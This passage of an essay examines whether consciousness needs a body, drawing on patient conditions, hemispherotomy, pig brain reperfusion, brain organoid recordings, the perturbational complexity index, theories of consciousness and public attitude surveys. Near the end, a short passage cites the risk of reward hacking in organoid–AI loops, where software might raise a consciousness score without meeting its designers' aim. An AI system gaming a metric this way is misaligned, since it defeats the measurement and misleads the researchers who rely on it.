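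The heart's effect on perception also depends on the kind of stimulus. *Cardiac Signals Facilitate the Breakthrough to Awareness of Emotional Stimuli* reports that while the heart is contracting, people are worse at processing weak touches but find fearful faces more intense. These results are good evidence that signals from the heart influence perception. They don't show that a person without those signals would have no experience, just as the effect of background noise on hearing doesn't show that hearing requires noise.

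Brain damage tests one version of the theory more directly. Bud Craig proposed that the insula, a region of cortex that receives signals from inside the body, is essential to the feeling self. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* quotes an interview with a patient who had lost the insula on both sides. The patient reported having a sense of self, and when the interviewer suggested that their mind was really somebody else's, asked when the brain transplant had taken place. Scientific American describes another patient, Roger, who could still tell when he was controlling a box on a computer screen and when a program was interfering. Both cases count strongly against the idea that a self can arise only in the insula. Damasio can accept them because he thinks feelings begin below the cortex.

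### People who lose part of the connection

Several conditions cut some of the traffic between the brain and the body. Each leaves something in place.

| Condition | What the person loses | What still reaches the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Locked-in syndrome | Almost all voluntary movement | Usually touch, sight, hearing and signals from the organs |
| Complete injury high in the spinal cord | Most feeling and voluntary movement below the neck | Sight, hearing, feeling in the face, and some organ signals through the vagus nerve |
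| Loss of touch and position sense | Light touch and awareness of where the limbs are | Pain, temperature, sight and signals from the organs |
| Dreaming | Most movement and much outside input | Some outside input and signals from the organs |
| Ketamine anaesthesia | At some doses, signals from both outside and inside the body | Changes in the blood, such as hormones and oxygen |
| Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome | All movement and much sensation | Some sensory signals and changes in the blood |

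Locked-in syndrome usually follows damage to the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord. Many patients can still blink and move their eyes up and down, and they use these movements to converse. Bayne and colleagues note that some lose even these movements, but there is every reason to think they remain conscious. Experience can therefore continue without movement, at least in someone who could move before.

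A complete injury high in the spinal cord removes most sensation below the neck. People with such injuries plainly have experiences and can describe them. It is less clear whether their emotions become weaker. George Hohmann interviewed 25 men with spinal injuries in 1966 and found that many reported less intense fear and anger, especially those with higher injuries. Later studies have often failed to find a general loss. The vagus nerve bypasses the spinal cord, so these people's brains still exchange some signals with the heart and gut.

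Ian Waterman lost touch and position sense below the neck at 19, after an infection. He could still feel pain and temperature, and his muscles worked, but he didn't know where his limbs were unless he looked. He taught himself to walk by watching his legs and planning each movement, and he could fall if the lights went out. His case shows how much of our experience of having a body depends on signals we rarely notice. It also shows that someone can lose these signals and remain the same conscious person.

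Dreams and anaesthesia shut out more of the outside world. *Foundations of Human Consciousness* describes experiments in which researchers gave anaesthetics to 39 men and studied sleep in 37. They woke the men from unresponsive states and immediately interviewed them. Most reported some experience that had come from within, such as a dream. At certain doses, ketamine also blocks signals from inside the body. Bayne and colleagues report that patients on ketamine can have vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences during surgery.

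Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, may be the closest natural approach to complete disconnection. Some patients become so unresponsive that doctors could mistake them for brain-dead. Many report intense dreams and hallucinations early in the illness. After recovering, some remember being vividly conscious while completely paralysed, although others remember little and are confused.

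These cases make it very unlikely that experience depends from moment to moment on sensing the world and acting on it. They are weaker evidence that a brain could have experiences without any body. Every patient had a body that supplied blood, hormones and a stable temperature, and the brainstem could still respond to changes in some of these. The patients had also spent years using their senses, so a paralysed person who dreams of walking may be drawing on memories of walking.

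### Children born without most of their cortex

In hydranencephaly, a child is born without most of the cerebral cortex, usually because the tissue was destroyed before birth. Doctors have often assumed that these children are unconscious. Merker (2007) challenged this in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, arguing that the upper brainstem may be able to support a conscious state by itself.

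*The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* quotes his account of how he gathered evidence. He read more than 26,000 emails between parents and carers, then spent a week with five families and recorded four hours of video. He also cites Alan Shewmon and colleagues, who examined four such children and judged them all to be conscious.

Aleman and Merker later surveyed 108 caregivers for *Consciousness without cortex* (2014). Around 90 answered a typical question. The table gives some of the results.

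| Question about the child | Percentage answering yes |
|---|---|
| Feels pain | 96 |
| Knows immediate family | 91 |
| Smiles | 89 |
| Recognises certain voices | 88 |
| Uses words meaningfully | 14 |
| Has touched or turned to a part of the body that hurt | 9 |

Some answers may be too generous, because parents hope that their child knows them and the researchers recruited them through support groups. But the caregivers did not say yes to everything. While 93% said their child could hear, only 31% gave an unqualified yes about sight. Many also described specific behaviour, such as a child smiling at familiar voices but not at strangers.

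It is harder to tell whether this behaviour involves experience. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* defends the usual view that people need a cortex for experience, and criticises Merker for relying on the movements of children with hydranencephaly and of rats without a cortex. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* adds that some of the children who appeared conscious still had a little cortex, including part of the frontal lobe. The behaviour is reason enough to give these children pain relief, but it doesn't establish that the brainstem alone is conscious.

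If Merker is right, the usual brain organoid may contain the wrong tissue for experience. It has cortical tissue but no brainstem or body, whereas the children have both but little cortex. Growing more cortex could then add detail to an experience, but it would not make experience possible. Laboratories could try to grow brainstem tissue too, though it would have no breathing or heartbeat to control.

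### Islands of awareness

Bayne and colleagues call a stream of experience an "island of awareness" if sensory input doesn't shape it and movement can't express it. They consider whether one might occur in a brain kept alive outside the skull, an organoid, or a part of the cortex that surgeons have disconnected. People who think experience depends on a brain's continuing interaction with its surroundings would expect none of the three to have experience. Most theories locate experience within the brain and allow for islands, but they disagree about which brain activity is necessary.

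The third possibility already exists in patients. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by cutting the connections between a damaged half of the brain and everything else, but leave the tissue and its blood supply in place. The patient continues to talk, feel and act with the other half, but cannot report whether the disconnected half is dreaming.

Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, recorded brain waves through the scalp in 10 awake children before and after such surgery. Seven had lost the connections of a whole hemisphere, and three of a large part of one. The researchers measured how the power P of the waves changed with their frequency f, using:

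P(f) = A × f^β

A sets the overall power, and the spectral exponent β describes how quickly power falls as frequency rises. Doubling the frequency reduces power to a quarter if β is −2 and to an eighth if β is −3, so slow waves dominate more when the exponent is more negative. Deep sleep and deep anaesthesia typically have a more negative exponent than wakefulness.

After surgery, the exponent became more negative in the disconnected cortex of all 10 children. Compared with values from 44 other children, the exponent on the connected side resembled wakefulness, while the exponent on the disconnected side fell between the two deeper stages of non-dreaming sleep. The recordings were made 7 to 35 months after surgery, so the pattern was lasting. The waves in the disconnected cortex were also smaller and slower than in normal deep sleep.

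Colombo and colleagues interpret this as provisional evidence that awareness in the disconnected cortex is absent or reduced. That seems reasonable, but people sometimes have experiences in deep sleep. They cite a survey in which about 70% of reports from the deepest stage described no experience and the rest described some. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can also be awake and conscious despite strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes could miss small areas that behave differently.

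Evidence from brain scans is less clear. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) studied a network of regions that becomes more active when people daydream or remember. They scanned 26 patients, eight of whom had enough intact tissue in the disconnected half for this analysis. Activity in the network's regions there still rose and fell together, much as in healthy people, but its tendency to move in the opposite direction to activity in regions outside the network was weaker.

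Bauer and colleagues call the network's activity necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. It may not even be necessary, because psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network during vivid experiences, as Colombo and colleagues point out. The network can also persist under anaesthesia and in deep sleep. The electrical recordings are therefore better evidence about whether the disconnected half is dreaming, and they suggest that it usually isn't.

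This doesn't show that the cortex needs a body, because the surgery also cuts the cortex off from the brainstem and thalamus, which normally keep it in a wakeful state. The connected half of the brain also lost its links to the other half but showed no significant slowing, which suggests that the disconnected cortex slowed mainly because it lost input from the brainstem and thalamus.

Animal experiments support this explanation. Bayne and colleagues describe isolated pieces of cortex measuring 10 by 6 millimetres that produced activity only once every 10 to 33 seconds. Larger pieces, measuring 30 by 20 millimetres, produced slow waves about once a second. This activity was more continuous but still resembled deep sleep.

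An engineer might be able to replace the missing input with electrical or chemical stimulation. Whether this could restore experience depends on what the deeper structures do. If the brainstem only wakes the cortex, stimulation could take its place. Bayne and colleagues compare this possibility to lightning starting a forest fire that a cigarette could also have started. But if brainstem activity is part of the experience, waking the cortex would leave out an essential component.

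### Pig brains restored after death

In 2019 Zvonimir Vrselja, Nenad Sestan and colleagues at Yale removed pigs' brains and connected them to a machine called BrainEx four hours after death. *Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology* describes a pump that sent an oxygen-carrying fluid through the vessels in pulses, like a heartbeat. Over the next six hours, circulation returned to small blood vessels, cells used energy again and some neurons could signal across synapses.

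The pigs' brains showed no coordinated electrical activity, and *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain* concludes that this ruled out a recovery of consciousness. But Bayne and colleagues note that the fluid contained substances that suppress neural activity. The brains were almost certainly not conscious, but we can't know from this experiment what they would have done without those substances.

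Later work has preserved more of the brain's function. Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues (2023), in *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)*, used a machine to control the brain's blood flow. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* describes isolated pig brains that shared a blood supply with a liver, which helped preserve their neurons and electrical activity. A liver cleans and adjusts the blood but gives the brain no sensory information about the world. Part of what a brain needs from a body may therefore be chemical regulation that a machine could provide.

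If someone restored organised, wakeful activity in such a brain, it would be strong evidence that experience can continue without a body. But we could infer little about organoids from it, because the pig, unlike an organoid, had a body until it died.

### What kind of body could an artificial system have?

A simulated world is the cheapest option. Software can calculate what a virtual body would see and feel, then stimulate the tissue accordingly, as the Pong and grid-world experiments did in a very simple way. The main limit is the connection between the software and the tissue. The CL1 has 59 electrodes, while each human optic nerve has about a million fibres. A simulation could still help test whether tissue needs a body to develop, if researchers gave some tissue consistent input from an early stage and compared it with tissue that received the same pulses in a random order.

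Robots extend the loop into the physical world, but the tissue still receives whatever the encoder sends it, whether the signal comes from a camera or a program. With a real robot, designers don't have to imagine every event in advance. But as with the "food" in the grid-world experiment, what happens to the robot needn't affect whether the neurons stay alive.

Living skin makes a robot look more like an organism. Shoji Takeuchi's group at the University of Tokyo has covered a robotic finger with human skin cells and later attached living skin to a robotic face that could smile. The skin could be repaired, but it had no nerves. To contribute to experience, it would need touch receptors and a way to send their signals to the grown brain.

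*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) proposes a machine that has to keep itself within safe limits, as living things do. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes their aim as an artificial equivalent of feeling, which would guide the machine away from danger. In Science News' *‘Feeling & Knowing’ explores the origin and evolution of consciousness*, Damasio suggests that a conscious robot would need some vulnerability.

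A minimal version is easy to program. Suppose a robot's ideal energy level is 100 and its present level is 60. If recharging raises the level to 70, the distance from the ideal falls from 40 to 30, and the program can count the difference of 10 as a reward. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger, though few people would conclude that it feels hungry.

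More elaborate regulation can produce helping behaviour. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) describes artificial agents that helped each other only when their internal states were linked, so that harm to one also affected the other. The link explains why the agents helped, but a program can calculate the rewards without feeling concern.

The most complete body for an artificial system would be a human one. In 2025 Carsten Charlesworth, Henry Greely and Hiromitsu Nakauchi proposed growing "bodyoids", human bodies made from stem cells without the brain structures needed for awareness or pain. They want to use bodyoids as a source of organs and for testing drugs, not to house artificial minds. Nobody has grown one, and doing so would require an artificial womb or some other way to support years of development.

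The brainstem controls breathing and helps regulate the heart, so keeping it would make the body easier to maintain. But if the brainstem can support experience, as Merker argues, a body grown without a cortex might already feel something. Removing the brainstem too would avoid that problem, but machines would have to do its work. Anyone who then wanted to add a grown brain would have to connect it to the eyes, the vagus nerve and the spinal cord, and surgeons can't yet restore the connections across a completely severed human spinal cord.

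## Looking for signs of experience in grown tissue

An organoid can't report or show an experience, so researchers can only examine the tissue itself. They mainly record its electrical activity and compare it with activity in human brains.

### Rhythms like those of premature babies

Much of the debate began with an experiment from Alysson Muotri's laboratory. Trujillo, Gao and colleagues recorded from cortical organoids over about ten months (*Complex oscillatory waves emerging from cortical organoids model early human brain network development*, 2019). By two months, many neurons were firing together in bursts, about one every 20 seconds according to *Brainwaves in Organoids?* in Discover. By six months, many bursts contained several waves, at two to three a second.

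The brains of premature babies also produce bursts of activity separated by quiet periods. The researchers trained a program on recordings from 39 premature babies to estimate a baby's age from features such as the timing of the bursts. They then ran the program on the same features measured in the organoids, and its age estimates tended to rise as the organoids grew older.

The organoids matched the babies only in how a few summary features changed over time. A program that estimates children's ages from their heights would also give rising estimates for a growing sapling. Organoids contain developing human neurons, so they have far more in common with babies than saplings do, but the age estimates don't show how much.

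Bursts and silences may not require much organisation. In *Spontaneous activation of cortical somatosensory networks depresses their excitability in preterm human neonates*, Whitehead, Laudiano-Dray and colleagues (2026) found that a premature baby's touch cortex briefly becomes harder to excite after a burst. Any network of neurons that excite one another and then need time to recover could produce a similar pattern. The baby's cortex was also responding to touches on the skin, and an organoid has no skin.

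Even an exact match wouldn't settle whether the tissue has experiences, because nobody knows whether such premature babies have them. Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?* reports that some researchers think the babies' brain activity is too simple for consciousness. Waves at two to three a second are also typical of deep sleep, when people often have no experience to report. In *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, Croxford and Bayne (2024) suggest that the babies' bursts of activity may prepare the brain for later abilities without being part of any experience.

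### Firing in order without any senses

In 2025 Tjitse van der Molen, Tal Sharf and colleagues reported that neurons in organoids also fire in a consistent order. Within each burst, some neurons fired in a nearly fixed sequence, while the timing of others varied more. Slices of cortex from newborn mice produced similar sequences, but cultures grown from separated cortical neurons did not. The organoids had never received sensory input, so the order must have come from the way the tissue developed.

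An earlier study, *Functional neuronal circuitry and oscillatory dynamics in human brain organoids*, found many weak connections around a much smaller network of strong ones. This suggests how a signal could reach the same neurons in the same order each time, by following the strong connections.

This weakens the argument that organised activity can't develop without sensory input. But events can follow a fixed order without representing anything, as falling dominoes do. An adult brain can use a sequence of firing to represent the places along a route, but an organoid has never moved through an environment. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* (Wood, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites Kenneth Kosik's suggestion that such networks may be ready to encode experience without yet having any.

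### Measuring the complexity of a response

Marcello Massimini and colleagues developed the perturbational complexity index (PCI), a measure of how a brain responds to a disturbance.

The researchers hold a magnetic coil against a person's head and send a brief pulse into the cortex, while electrodes on the scalp record the response. They repeat this many times and average the recordings to remove activity unrelated to the pulse. They make a table with a row for each place in the cortex and a column for each moment. An entry is 1 if the pulse clearly changed activity there at that moment, and 0 if it did not.

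Finally, a computer compresses the table. If only one small area responds, nearly all the entries are 0 and the table compresses well. It also compresses well if every area responds in the same way, because one row then describes them all. A table is hard to compress when the pulse affects many areas and they respond differently. The formula is:

PCI = c × log₂L / (L × H)

L is the number of entries in the table, and c is the number of new patterns the computer finds as it reads through them. H corrects for the balance of 1s and 0s, and equals 1 when there are equal numbers of each. For a table with 1,024 entries, half of them 1s, the PCI is 20 × 10 / 1,024, or about 0.20, if the computer finds 20 patterns, and about 0.49 if it finds 50.

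Silvia Casarotto, Massimini and colleagues set a threshold in 2016 by testing 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. Some were awake during the test, and others were asleep or under anaesthesia and reported afterwards whether they had experienced anything. The threshold, 0.31, separated everyone who had been conscious from everyone who had not. Of 38 brain-damaged patients who showed small signs of awareness, 36 were above it.

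### Taking the test into a dish

Other tests for unresponsive patients rely on abilities that an organoid lacks. A doctor may ask a patient to imagine something while scanning for the matching brain activity, or play a series of sounds and check for a response when the pattern changes. PCI doesn't require the patient to hear or understand anything, so in 2018 Andrea Lavazza and Massimini proposed adapting it for organoids. Electrodes could stimulate the tissue and record its response.

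A related 2018 experiment by Mattia D'Andola, Maria Sanchez-Vives and colleagues shows that this is practical. They measured the complexity of responses in slices of ferret cortex. The responses were simple while the slices produced slow, sleep-like waves, and became more complex when the researchers added substances that imitate chemicals of the waking brain. The measure could detect a change in the state of the tissue, but few people would conclude that the slices had become conscious.

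Researchers can't use the PCI threshold of 0.31 to determine whether an organoid is conscious. They know what that value means in people because they could ask them what they had experienced. The same measurement can mean something different in another species. For example, a body temperature of 40°C is a fever in a person but normal for many birds. Croxford and Bayne argue that organoids differ so much from people that the threshold may not apply to them, which could lead to both false positives and missed cases.

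The score also depends on the equipment. The human version measures responses across the whole cortex, which spans many centimetres. An organoid is a few millimetres wide, so its electrodes record much smaller groups of neurons. Changing the strength of the pulse or the number of recording sites could change the score even if the tissue stayed the same.

A complex response might also come from something with no experience. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a very simple system could score highly by giving a random response whenever a pulse crosses a threshold. Averaging over many pulses would remove most of the response if it differed each time, but a device that replayed the same irregular pattern after every pulse could still score highly.

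PCI would be more useful for tracking one organoid over time. If it rose sharply after researchers joined the organoid to other tissue or changed its chemistry, that would show that the organoid's parts had begun to interact differently. The researchers could agree in advance to stop and review the experiment after such a rise, without claiming to know that the organoid was conscious.

A test like this would matter most to anyone trying to produce consciousness deliberately. In *‘Consciousnessoids’*, Lavazza discusses joining separately grown brain regions to study how consciousness arises. He also thinks experimenting on human organoids that might be partly conscious would be ethically very questionable. Without a calibrated test, researchers wouldn't know when an organoid had become partly conscious.

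### The case against organoid consciousness

Croxford and Bayne discuss only disembodied organoids, which have no sensory input and no way to act. They don't think such an organoid deserves special precautions merely because we can't rule out that it is conscious, since some theories allow for conscious plants too. They would require a reasonable suspicion that it is conscious, based on assumptions that experts broadly share.

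Their first argument is that a brain must develop in a body, and interact with the world through it, to have a real chance of being conscious. They compare consciousness with reading. A creature that had never seen text might somehow be able to read, but every known reader has had a lot of contact with text.

They also describe people born with cataracts in both eyes, who have lasting difficulty seeing detail and shape if surgeons remove the cataracts after the age of ten. People who develop cataracts as adults can see normally as soon as surgeons remove them, even decades later. The developing brain therefore needs visual input to organise itself for normal sight.

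The cataract evidence is good, but it concerns what people can see, not whether they have experiences at all. People who had surgery late still have visual experiences, and they were conscious in other ways before it. The comparison with reading has a similar problem. Readers need text because text is part of what reading is, but it is disputed whether a body is part of what experience is or merely something all known conscious beings have had.

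Their second argument is that conscious states represent something and an organoid's activity doesn't. Seaweed on a beach might happen to spell "dragon", but it isn't a word unless someone or something treats it as one. Similarly, a burst of spikes in an organoid doesn't represent a sound or an injury just because a similar burst would in a person's brain. Some other process has to use the burst as information about the sound or injury.

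I think this is the stronger argument against present organoids having experience, because it explains what the missing connections to the world would contribute. But it applies less clearly to more elaborate tissue. When capsaicin triggers activity in Pașca's pain pathway, that activity carries information about the chemical. The cortical end receives the signal but doesn't obviously use it for anything. The argument would be weaker if researchers added tissue that used the signal.

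The claim about bodies also depends on accepting that experience is a kind of representation. Croxford and Bayne say that many theories share this assumption but integrated information theory does not, so they acknowledge that supporters of that theory needn't accept the claim.

Jonathan Birch gives a simpler reason for scepticism in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (2024). People generally agree that a brain-dead person isn't sentient, and current organoids also lack a working brainstem. Birch still sees early warning signs that organoid research could produce sentience soon. Growing brainstem tissue might not be enough for sentience, however. Croxford and Bayne read Merker's theory as requiring the brainstem to combine information about the body with information about the outside world, and a disembodied organoid has neither kind of information.

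The philosopher Matthew Owen argues in Undark's *Why Lab-Grown Brain Cells Might Never Become Conscious* that consciousness always belongs to a subject, such as a person, who uses a brain to be conscious. On his view, if an organoid is only a part and not a subject, it can't be conscious however active it becomes. But this doesn't give us a way to recognise a subject. The disconnected half of a child's brain is also only a part, but researchers still thought it was worth testing whether it might be dreaming.

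### The case against dismissing it

Wood and colleagues argue that scientists have been too confident in denying that an organoid could become conscious soon, though they don't claim that any organoid is conscious. Heart organoids start to beat when they mature, and brain organoids have already developed synapses, networks and rhythms. Wood and colleagues ask why consciousness should be the one brain function that never appears.

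It also seems inconsistent to them that scientists rely on the resemblance between organoids and human brains when studying disease but ignore it when discussing consciousness. Scientists value organoids because they develop like a human brain, and a human brain becomes conscious at some point in its development.

An organoid can be a useful model without resembling the brain in every way. For example, it can show how a mutation affects young neurons without reproducing the connections between distant parts of the brain. The heart is a misleading comparison because a single heart muscle cell can beat alone in a dish. If experience depends on how large numbers of neurons work together, tissue could contain mature neurons without having experience.

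Wood and colleagues limit their argument to assembloids and to unguided organoids that contain several brain regions. This excludes some of their best evidence, because Trujillo and colleagues' organoids contained only cortical tissue. Those organoids' resemblance to premature babies is therefore weak evidence about tissue with several regions.

The discussion of timing has a similar gap. Wood and colleagues note that gene activity in some organoids resembles that of a fetal brain up to 24 weeks after conception. In a fetus, connections between the thalamus and cortex form at around 24 to 28 weeks, and some researchers think these are necessary for feeling pain. But a cortical organoid with similar gene activity won't form these connections at any age unless its neurons have a thalamus to connect to.

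Other researchers besides Lavazza take the possibility seriously. Muotri told Scientific American that he might need a conscious organoid to study some human disorders properly. Madeline Lancaster, who developed the first brain organoids, thought existing ones were too primitive to be conscious, but she said that if a fly is conscious, an advanced organoid conceivably could be too. Comparing neuron counts wouldn't settle the question, because a fly's brain has fewer neurons than many organoids do, but they form specialised circuits connected to its eyes, legs and wings.

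### Does removing barriers produce a brain?

The argument from natural development is based on the assumption that human cells already contain the plan for a brain, and that researchers only need to remove whatever stops the cells from carrying it out. We can partly test this assumption by looking at what happened when researchers removed one such barrier.

The results so far are mixed. Slicing organoids to let oxygen in allowed them to form the upper-layer neurons that many organoids lack, and Arlotta's long-lived organoids began to mature beyond the fetal stage. Grafting removes several barriers at once, but the human tissue that Revah and colleagues grafted into rats still formed no visible cortical layers.

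The cells therefore seem able to become mature neurons and form local circuits without detailed instructions, but not to produce a brain's overall layout. That layout depends partly on signals from the embryo's signalling centres, which more nutrients and time wouldn't give an organoid.

Wood and colleagues might reply that sceptics have been wrong before. They say organoids have overcome earlier doubts that human brain development could happen outside an embryo. But the work they cite, by Arlotta, succeeded in growing organoids with a consistent mix of cells, and that mix doesn't give them a brain's connections. Future methods may do better, probably by supplying more of the missing organisation from outside.

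### Two theories, different verdicts

The two theories introduced earlier disagree even about a simple organoid. Integrated information theory doesn't require a body, outside input or a minimum number of neurons. An organoid's neurons affect one another directly, often in both directions, so under this theory a group of them could form a unified whole with some experience. According to Wood and colleagues, the theory sets an exceptionally low threshold for experience. But Christof Koch, one of its best-known supporters, told Scientific American he doubted that any existing organoid would reach it.

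Global workspace theory requires specialised processes that share information, so a signal must carry information that different systems can use in different ways. Widespread activity isn't enough, because during some epileptic seizures activity spreads across much of the brain and the person loses consciousness. A burst that spreads through an organoid might therefore look like a broadcast without carrying such information, though Wood and colleagues suggest that this kind of activity could make scepticism harder to defend.

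| Tissue | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Cortical organoid | May have some experience if its neurons form a unified whole | No experience, because it has no specialised systems to share information |
| Organoid with several regions | Depends on whether the regions form one whole or several | No experience unless the regions do different jobs and share information |
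| Pain-pathway assembloid | Probably no single experience across the chain if signals mostly travel one way, though parts might have their own | No experience, because it passes a signal along without broadcasting it |
| Silent organoid whose neurons could still fire | May have some experience | No experience, because it isn't broadcasting anything |

The last row shows a disagreement that better recordings wouldn't resolve. In integrated information theory, experience depends on how the parts of a system can affect one another, so quiet neurons may still contribute to it, whereas in global workspace theory it depends on what information the system is actually sharing. Supporters of the two theories could therefore accept the same recordings of a silent organoid and still disagree about whether it has experience.

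The theories also differ on which tissue deserves most attention. Wood and colleagues focus on organoids with several regions, which makes sense if consciousness needs a workspace. Integrated information theory gives less reason for this focus, since a single well-connected region could be more unified than several loosely connected ones.

Anil Seth told Scientific American that confidence in an organoid's consciousness would mostly depend on which theory someone already believed. Chandaria and colleagues' model deals with this problem for artificial intelligence by weighing each kind of theory separately. We can do something similar for an organoid. Suppose someone gives integrated information theory a 10% chance of being right, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the organoid is conscious if it is. If they put the chance at 1% on every other theory, their overall estimate is:

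0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.059

Nearly all of this 5.9% comes from one theory. If the person's confidence in that theory fell to 1%, the estimate would fall to about 1.5%, even with no change in the organoid. The calculation can't establish which theory is right, but people who disagree can use it to find the assumption behind their disagreement.

### Testing for agency

Kagan, Earp and colleagues propose a more measurable question, which is whether a system changes how it processes information. They think a system must do this to have agency, roughly the capacity to act for itself, but they don't offer it as a test for consciousness.

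Their hierarchy has three levels. A reactive system, such as a simple thermostat, has no memory. A system with memory can respond differently depending on earlier inputs, but it follows a fixed rule. An adaptive system changes the rule itself because of its own activity. They describe adaptive systems with two equations:

Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

I is the input, R the response and ε random noise. T is the rule that turns the input into the response, and G determines how each response changes that rule. For example, suppose a unit fires when its input is above a threshold of 4, and the threshold rises by 1 each time it fires. An input of 5 makes it fire once, but the threshold is then 5, so the same input doesn't make it fire again.

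Researchers could apply this approach to tissue by repeating the same stimulation and checking whether the response gradually changes. Most living cultures would probably pass, because activity changes their synapses, but many things that few people think are conscious would probably pass too. The paper's example of an adaptive system is a simulated electronic component that adjusts its sensitivity based on its recent activity, and the paper also lists artificial neural networks.

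The test can therefore rule out some claims of agency, but it can't show whether a culture feels anything. Kagan, Earp and colleagues accept that a system could meet their condition without having agency, and say that agency without consciousness wouldn't give a system moral status.

### Why hybrids are harder to assess

Suppose a laboratory connects an organoid to a language model, and the combined system says convincingly that it is frightened. The words come from the model, which has learned from huge amounts of human writing about fear and could produce them without the organoid. Yet the organoid may be the part that someone suspects of having experience.

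An experimenter could check whether the organoid affects what the system says by secretly replacing the organoid's signals with recorded or random ones. If the system still talks about fear just as often and in the same circumstances, its words aren't evidence about the organoid. If its words change, the organoid has some influence, but that doesn't make the words the organoid's own report, since a weather sensor could also change what a language model says without feeling cold.

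The other tests have the same problem. A program that chooses each stimulus based on the tissue's earlier responses could make the whole system adaptive even if the tissue followed a fixed rule. It could also make the system's response to a pulse more complex. Researchers would have to test the tissue with the software disconnected or held fixed, then see what changed when the software ran normally again.

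Optimisation could make this worse. In *Integrating neural organoids and AI*, Harris and colleagues (2026) list reward hacking, in which a program raises its score without achieving what its designers wanted, as a plausible risk in closed loops. If researchers rewarded a program for raising an organoid's PCI, it might find stimulation that produced high scores without making experience more likely, which would make the score less useful as a warning sign.

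Harris and colleagues think concern about consciousness in hybrids distracts from more immediate problems, such as software errors and the privacy of patients' data. They also point out that researchers generally treat brain tissue removed from people and animals as non-conscious, even though it can be larger and more mature than an organoid.

That comparison is a reason not to make an exception for organoids, but nobody has shown that the removed tissue has no experience. The comparison also doesn't cover a hybrid whose tissue is used to sense and act from an early stage. Croxford and Bayne deliberately leave such systems out of their argument. They doubt that organoids have experience partly because organoids lack a history of interaction, which connecting one to a robot or a simulated world could provide.

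A hybrid could therefore become a better candidate for experience while its words became worse evidence of it. An organoid that spent years controlling a robot might develop representations that an isolated one never would. But if a language model produced the robot's speech, asking the robot how it felt would still mainly test the language model.

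## What scientists, donors and the public think, and the rules in force

No test can yet settle whether lab-grown tissue feels anything, so laboratories and governments have to decide what to allow without knowing. Surveys and interviews show which experiments people would accept and what worries them about the others, but they can't replace such a test. Even if 90% of neuroscientists thought an organoid was unconscious, they would be relying on the same disputed theories as the other 10%.

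### Scientists who grow organoids

For *Human cerebral organoids*, Lavazza and Chinaia (2023) interviewed 21 researchers who worked with brain organoids every day. Lavazza and Chinaia used broad bands instead of exact numbers to report how common each view was.

At least 17 of the 21 doubted that existing organoids could become conscious, but only four to nine were also sceptical about future ones. Between 10 and 16 said detecting consciousness would affect how researchers should use organoids. One or two thought it would matter little, because an organoid's consciousness would be like a fly's or a grasshopper's. At least 17 saw no difference between an animal with a human organoid graft and any other animal.

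They were more worried about consent. Between 10 and 16 of them thought donors should know specifically that their cells might become brain organoids, while 4 to 9 thought this unnecessary.

The 21 interviewees know the tissue well, but their careers depend on it, which gives them a reason to prefer few restrictions. Many of the researchers invited never replied. The interviews ended in February 2022, before scientists reported the pain-pathway assembloid or the five-year-old organoids, so some interviewees may have changed their minds.

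### Patients, donors and the public

*Human brain organoids and stakeholders' attitudes* (Inarimori, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies of what people think about brain organoids. The review found broad but conditional support. The table gives some of the results.

| Who took part | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and parents of patients, US | 60 interviews | General support, with some concern about consciousness |
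| Cell donors and parents of child donors, US | 67 interviews | Most accepted broad consent for health research but wanted continuing contact |
| Patients with neurological disorders, Netherlands | 19 people in focus groups | Accepted a role for companies but feared excessive profit and loss of control |
| Public, US | 2,095 surveyed, 35 interviewed | Most supported the research, however conscious they assumed organoids were |
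| Public, US | 964 surveyed | Opposition was linked to conservative views and religiosity |
| Public, UK, US and elsewhere | 357 people given imaginary cases | Moral judgments depended partly on whether the organoid might feel pain or see |
| Public, Japan | 326 surveyed | 36% rejected broad consent for making brain organoids |

Broad consent means agreeing in advance to a wide range of future uses. Another 37% of the Japanese group said their answer would depend on the circumstances, so at most 27% accepted broad consent outright. Even a perfectly random sample of 326 would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, which is too small to turn 27% into a majority.

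People in Japan also rated "unanticipated risks", commercialisation and reproductive cloning as more worrying than consciousness. Inarimori and colleagues conclude that consciousness shouldn't overshadow more immediate problems. That is sensible, but the ranking is weak evidence for it because "unanticipated risks" included what organoids might experience.

The large American survey and the experiment with imaginary cases may have measured different things, which could explain why their results seem to conflict on whether consciousness matters to people. Someone can think it wrong to hurt an organoid that feels pain and still support organoid research, if they trust scientists to avoid hurting it. The imaginary cases were also hard to follow, and the researchers excluded roughly a quarter of participants for failing comprehension checks.

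The wording of a question also affects people's answers. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids*, a British report from May 2026, describes American research in which people were less supportive of grafting human tissue into animals if the question called the animals "humanised". An organoid grown from a donor's cells shares the donor's DNA but not their memories, and some participants felt that it remained connected to the donor.

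None of the 13 studies is about biological computers. Support for organoids in medicine may not extend to such computers, since that support may depend on hope for treatments, and several of the studies found unease about commercial use.

### Precaution and what it costs

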